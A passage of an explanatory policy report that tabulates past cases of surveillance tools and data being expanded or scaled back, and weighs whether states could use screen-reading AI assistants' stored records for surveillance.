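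| Databases of image hashes | Finding copies of child abuse images | In 2016 large platforms announced a similar database for terrorist content | Governments pressed for it and the technique was ready |
| TraceTogether, Singapore's Covid-19 app (2020) | Tracing contacts | In 2021 the government confirmed that police could use the data, then limited this to serious crimes | General police powers already covered the data; public anger brought the limit |
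| The EU's exemption for voluntary scanning (2021) | Bridging the time until a permanent law | The EU extended it, let it lapse, and restored it without encrypted messages | Each expiry date forced a vote |
| Apple's nudity protection for children (2021) | Pictures in Apple's Messages app | Apple extended it to some other apps | Apple could do so by itself |
| Green Dam, China's PC filter (2009) | Compulsory installation on new PCs | The government postponed the requirement indefinitely | Users, PC makers and the US government objected |
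| Apple's scanner for iCloud photos (2021) | Finding known abuse images | Apple dropped it before launch | Apple came under criticism and could still walk away |
| Compulsory EU scanning of encrypted messages (2022) | Finding abuse images and grooming | The Parliament and the Council both rejected it | It needed the consent of both |
| Britain's first order to Apple over backups (2025) | Access to users' data worldwide | A second order reportedly covered only British users | The US government intervened |

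The listed cases all made the news, so they are not a representative sample. Nobody can count the systems that expanded in secret, and systems that stayed within their limits seldom get written about. Supporters of scanning can fairly point out that companies have compared pictures on their servers with lists of known abuse images since about 2009, and that there is no public case of a government slipping a political picture onto one of the main lists.

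Cleanfeed and TraceTogether expanded when the tool or data already existed and an existing law covered it, so no vote was needed. The plans that were scaled back or dropped still needed agreement from a parliament, a company or a foreign government. Purpose mattered less, since Cleanfeed, which a court widened, and Apple's photo scanner, which never ran, were both meant to target child abuse images.

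Expiry dates have had mixed results. The EU's temporary exemption has outlasted its original end date by more than two years, and the Council wants to make it permanent. But the April 2026 deadline gave the Parliament a chance to refuse an extension, and without that deadline the encryption clause would probably not exist.

A screen-reading assistant's stored records resemble the TraceTogether data, since they serve a convenient purpose and ordinary warrants already cover them. Using the assistant to look for content on a state's behalf would need new software and, in most democracies, probably a new law. The British bill could make this easier. A phone that already checks every picture for nudity would need a different model, and perhaps only a ministerial order, to check for something else.

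### Has a state used an assistant this way?

No public case shows a state using a screen-reading assistant for surveillance. In the closest cases, American investigators obtained a ChatGPT user's records, German investigators linked their own computer to suspects' messaging accounts, and police used forensic tools to recover message text from notification data stored on iPhones.

British law forbids a company to reveal a secret order, so the lack of a known order aimed at an assistant is weak evidence that none exists. The evidence is stronger for warrants, because records seized under them usually surface in court, as in the OpenAI case, and no prosecutor seems yet to have produced a Recall snapshot or a saved Siri conversation that reproduced an encrypted chat. But few devices hold such records so far, since Siri AI has been out for less than three months and most Windows PCs can't run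 Recall.

States can also get this information in other ways, such as through spyware or Ben's unlocked phone. The additional information they could get from an assistant is mainly what Ana or Ben has since deleted.
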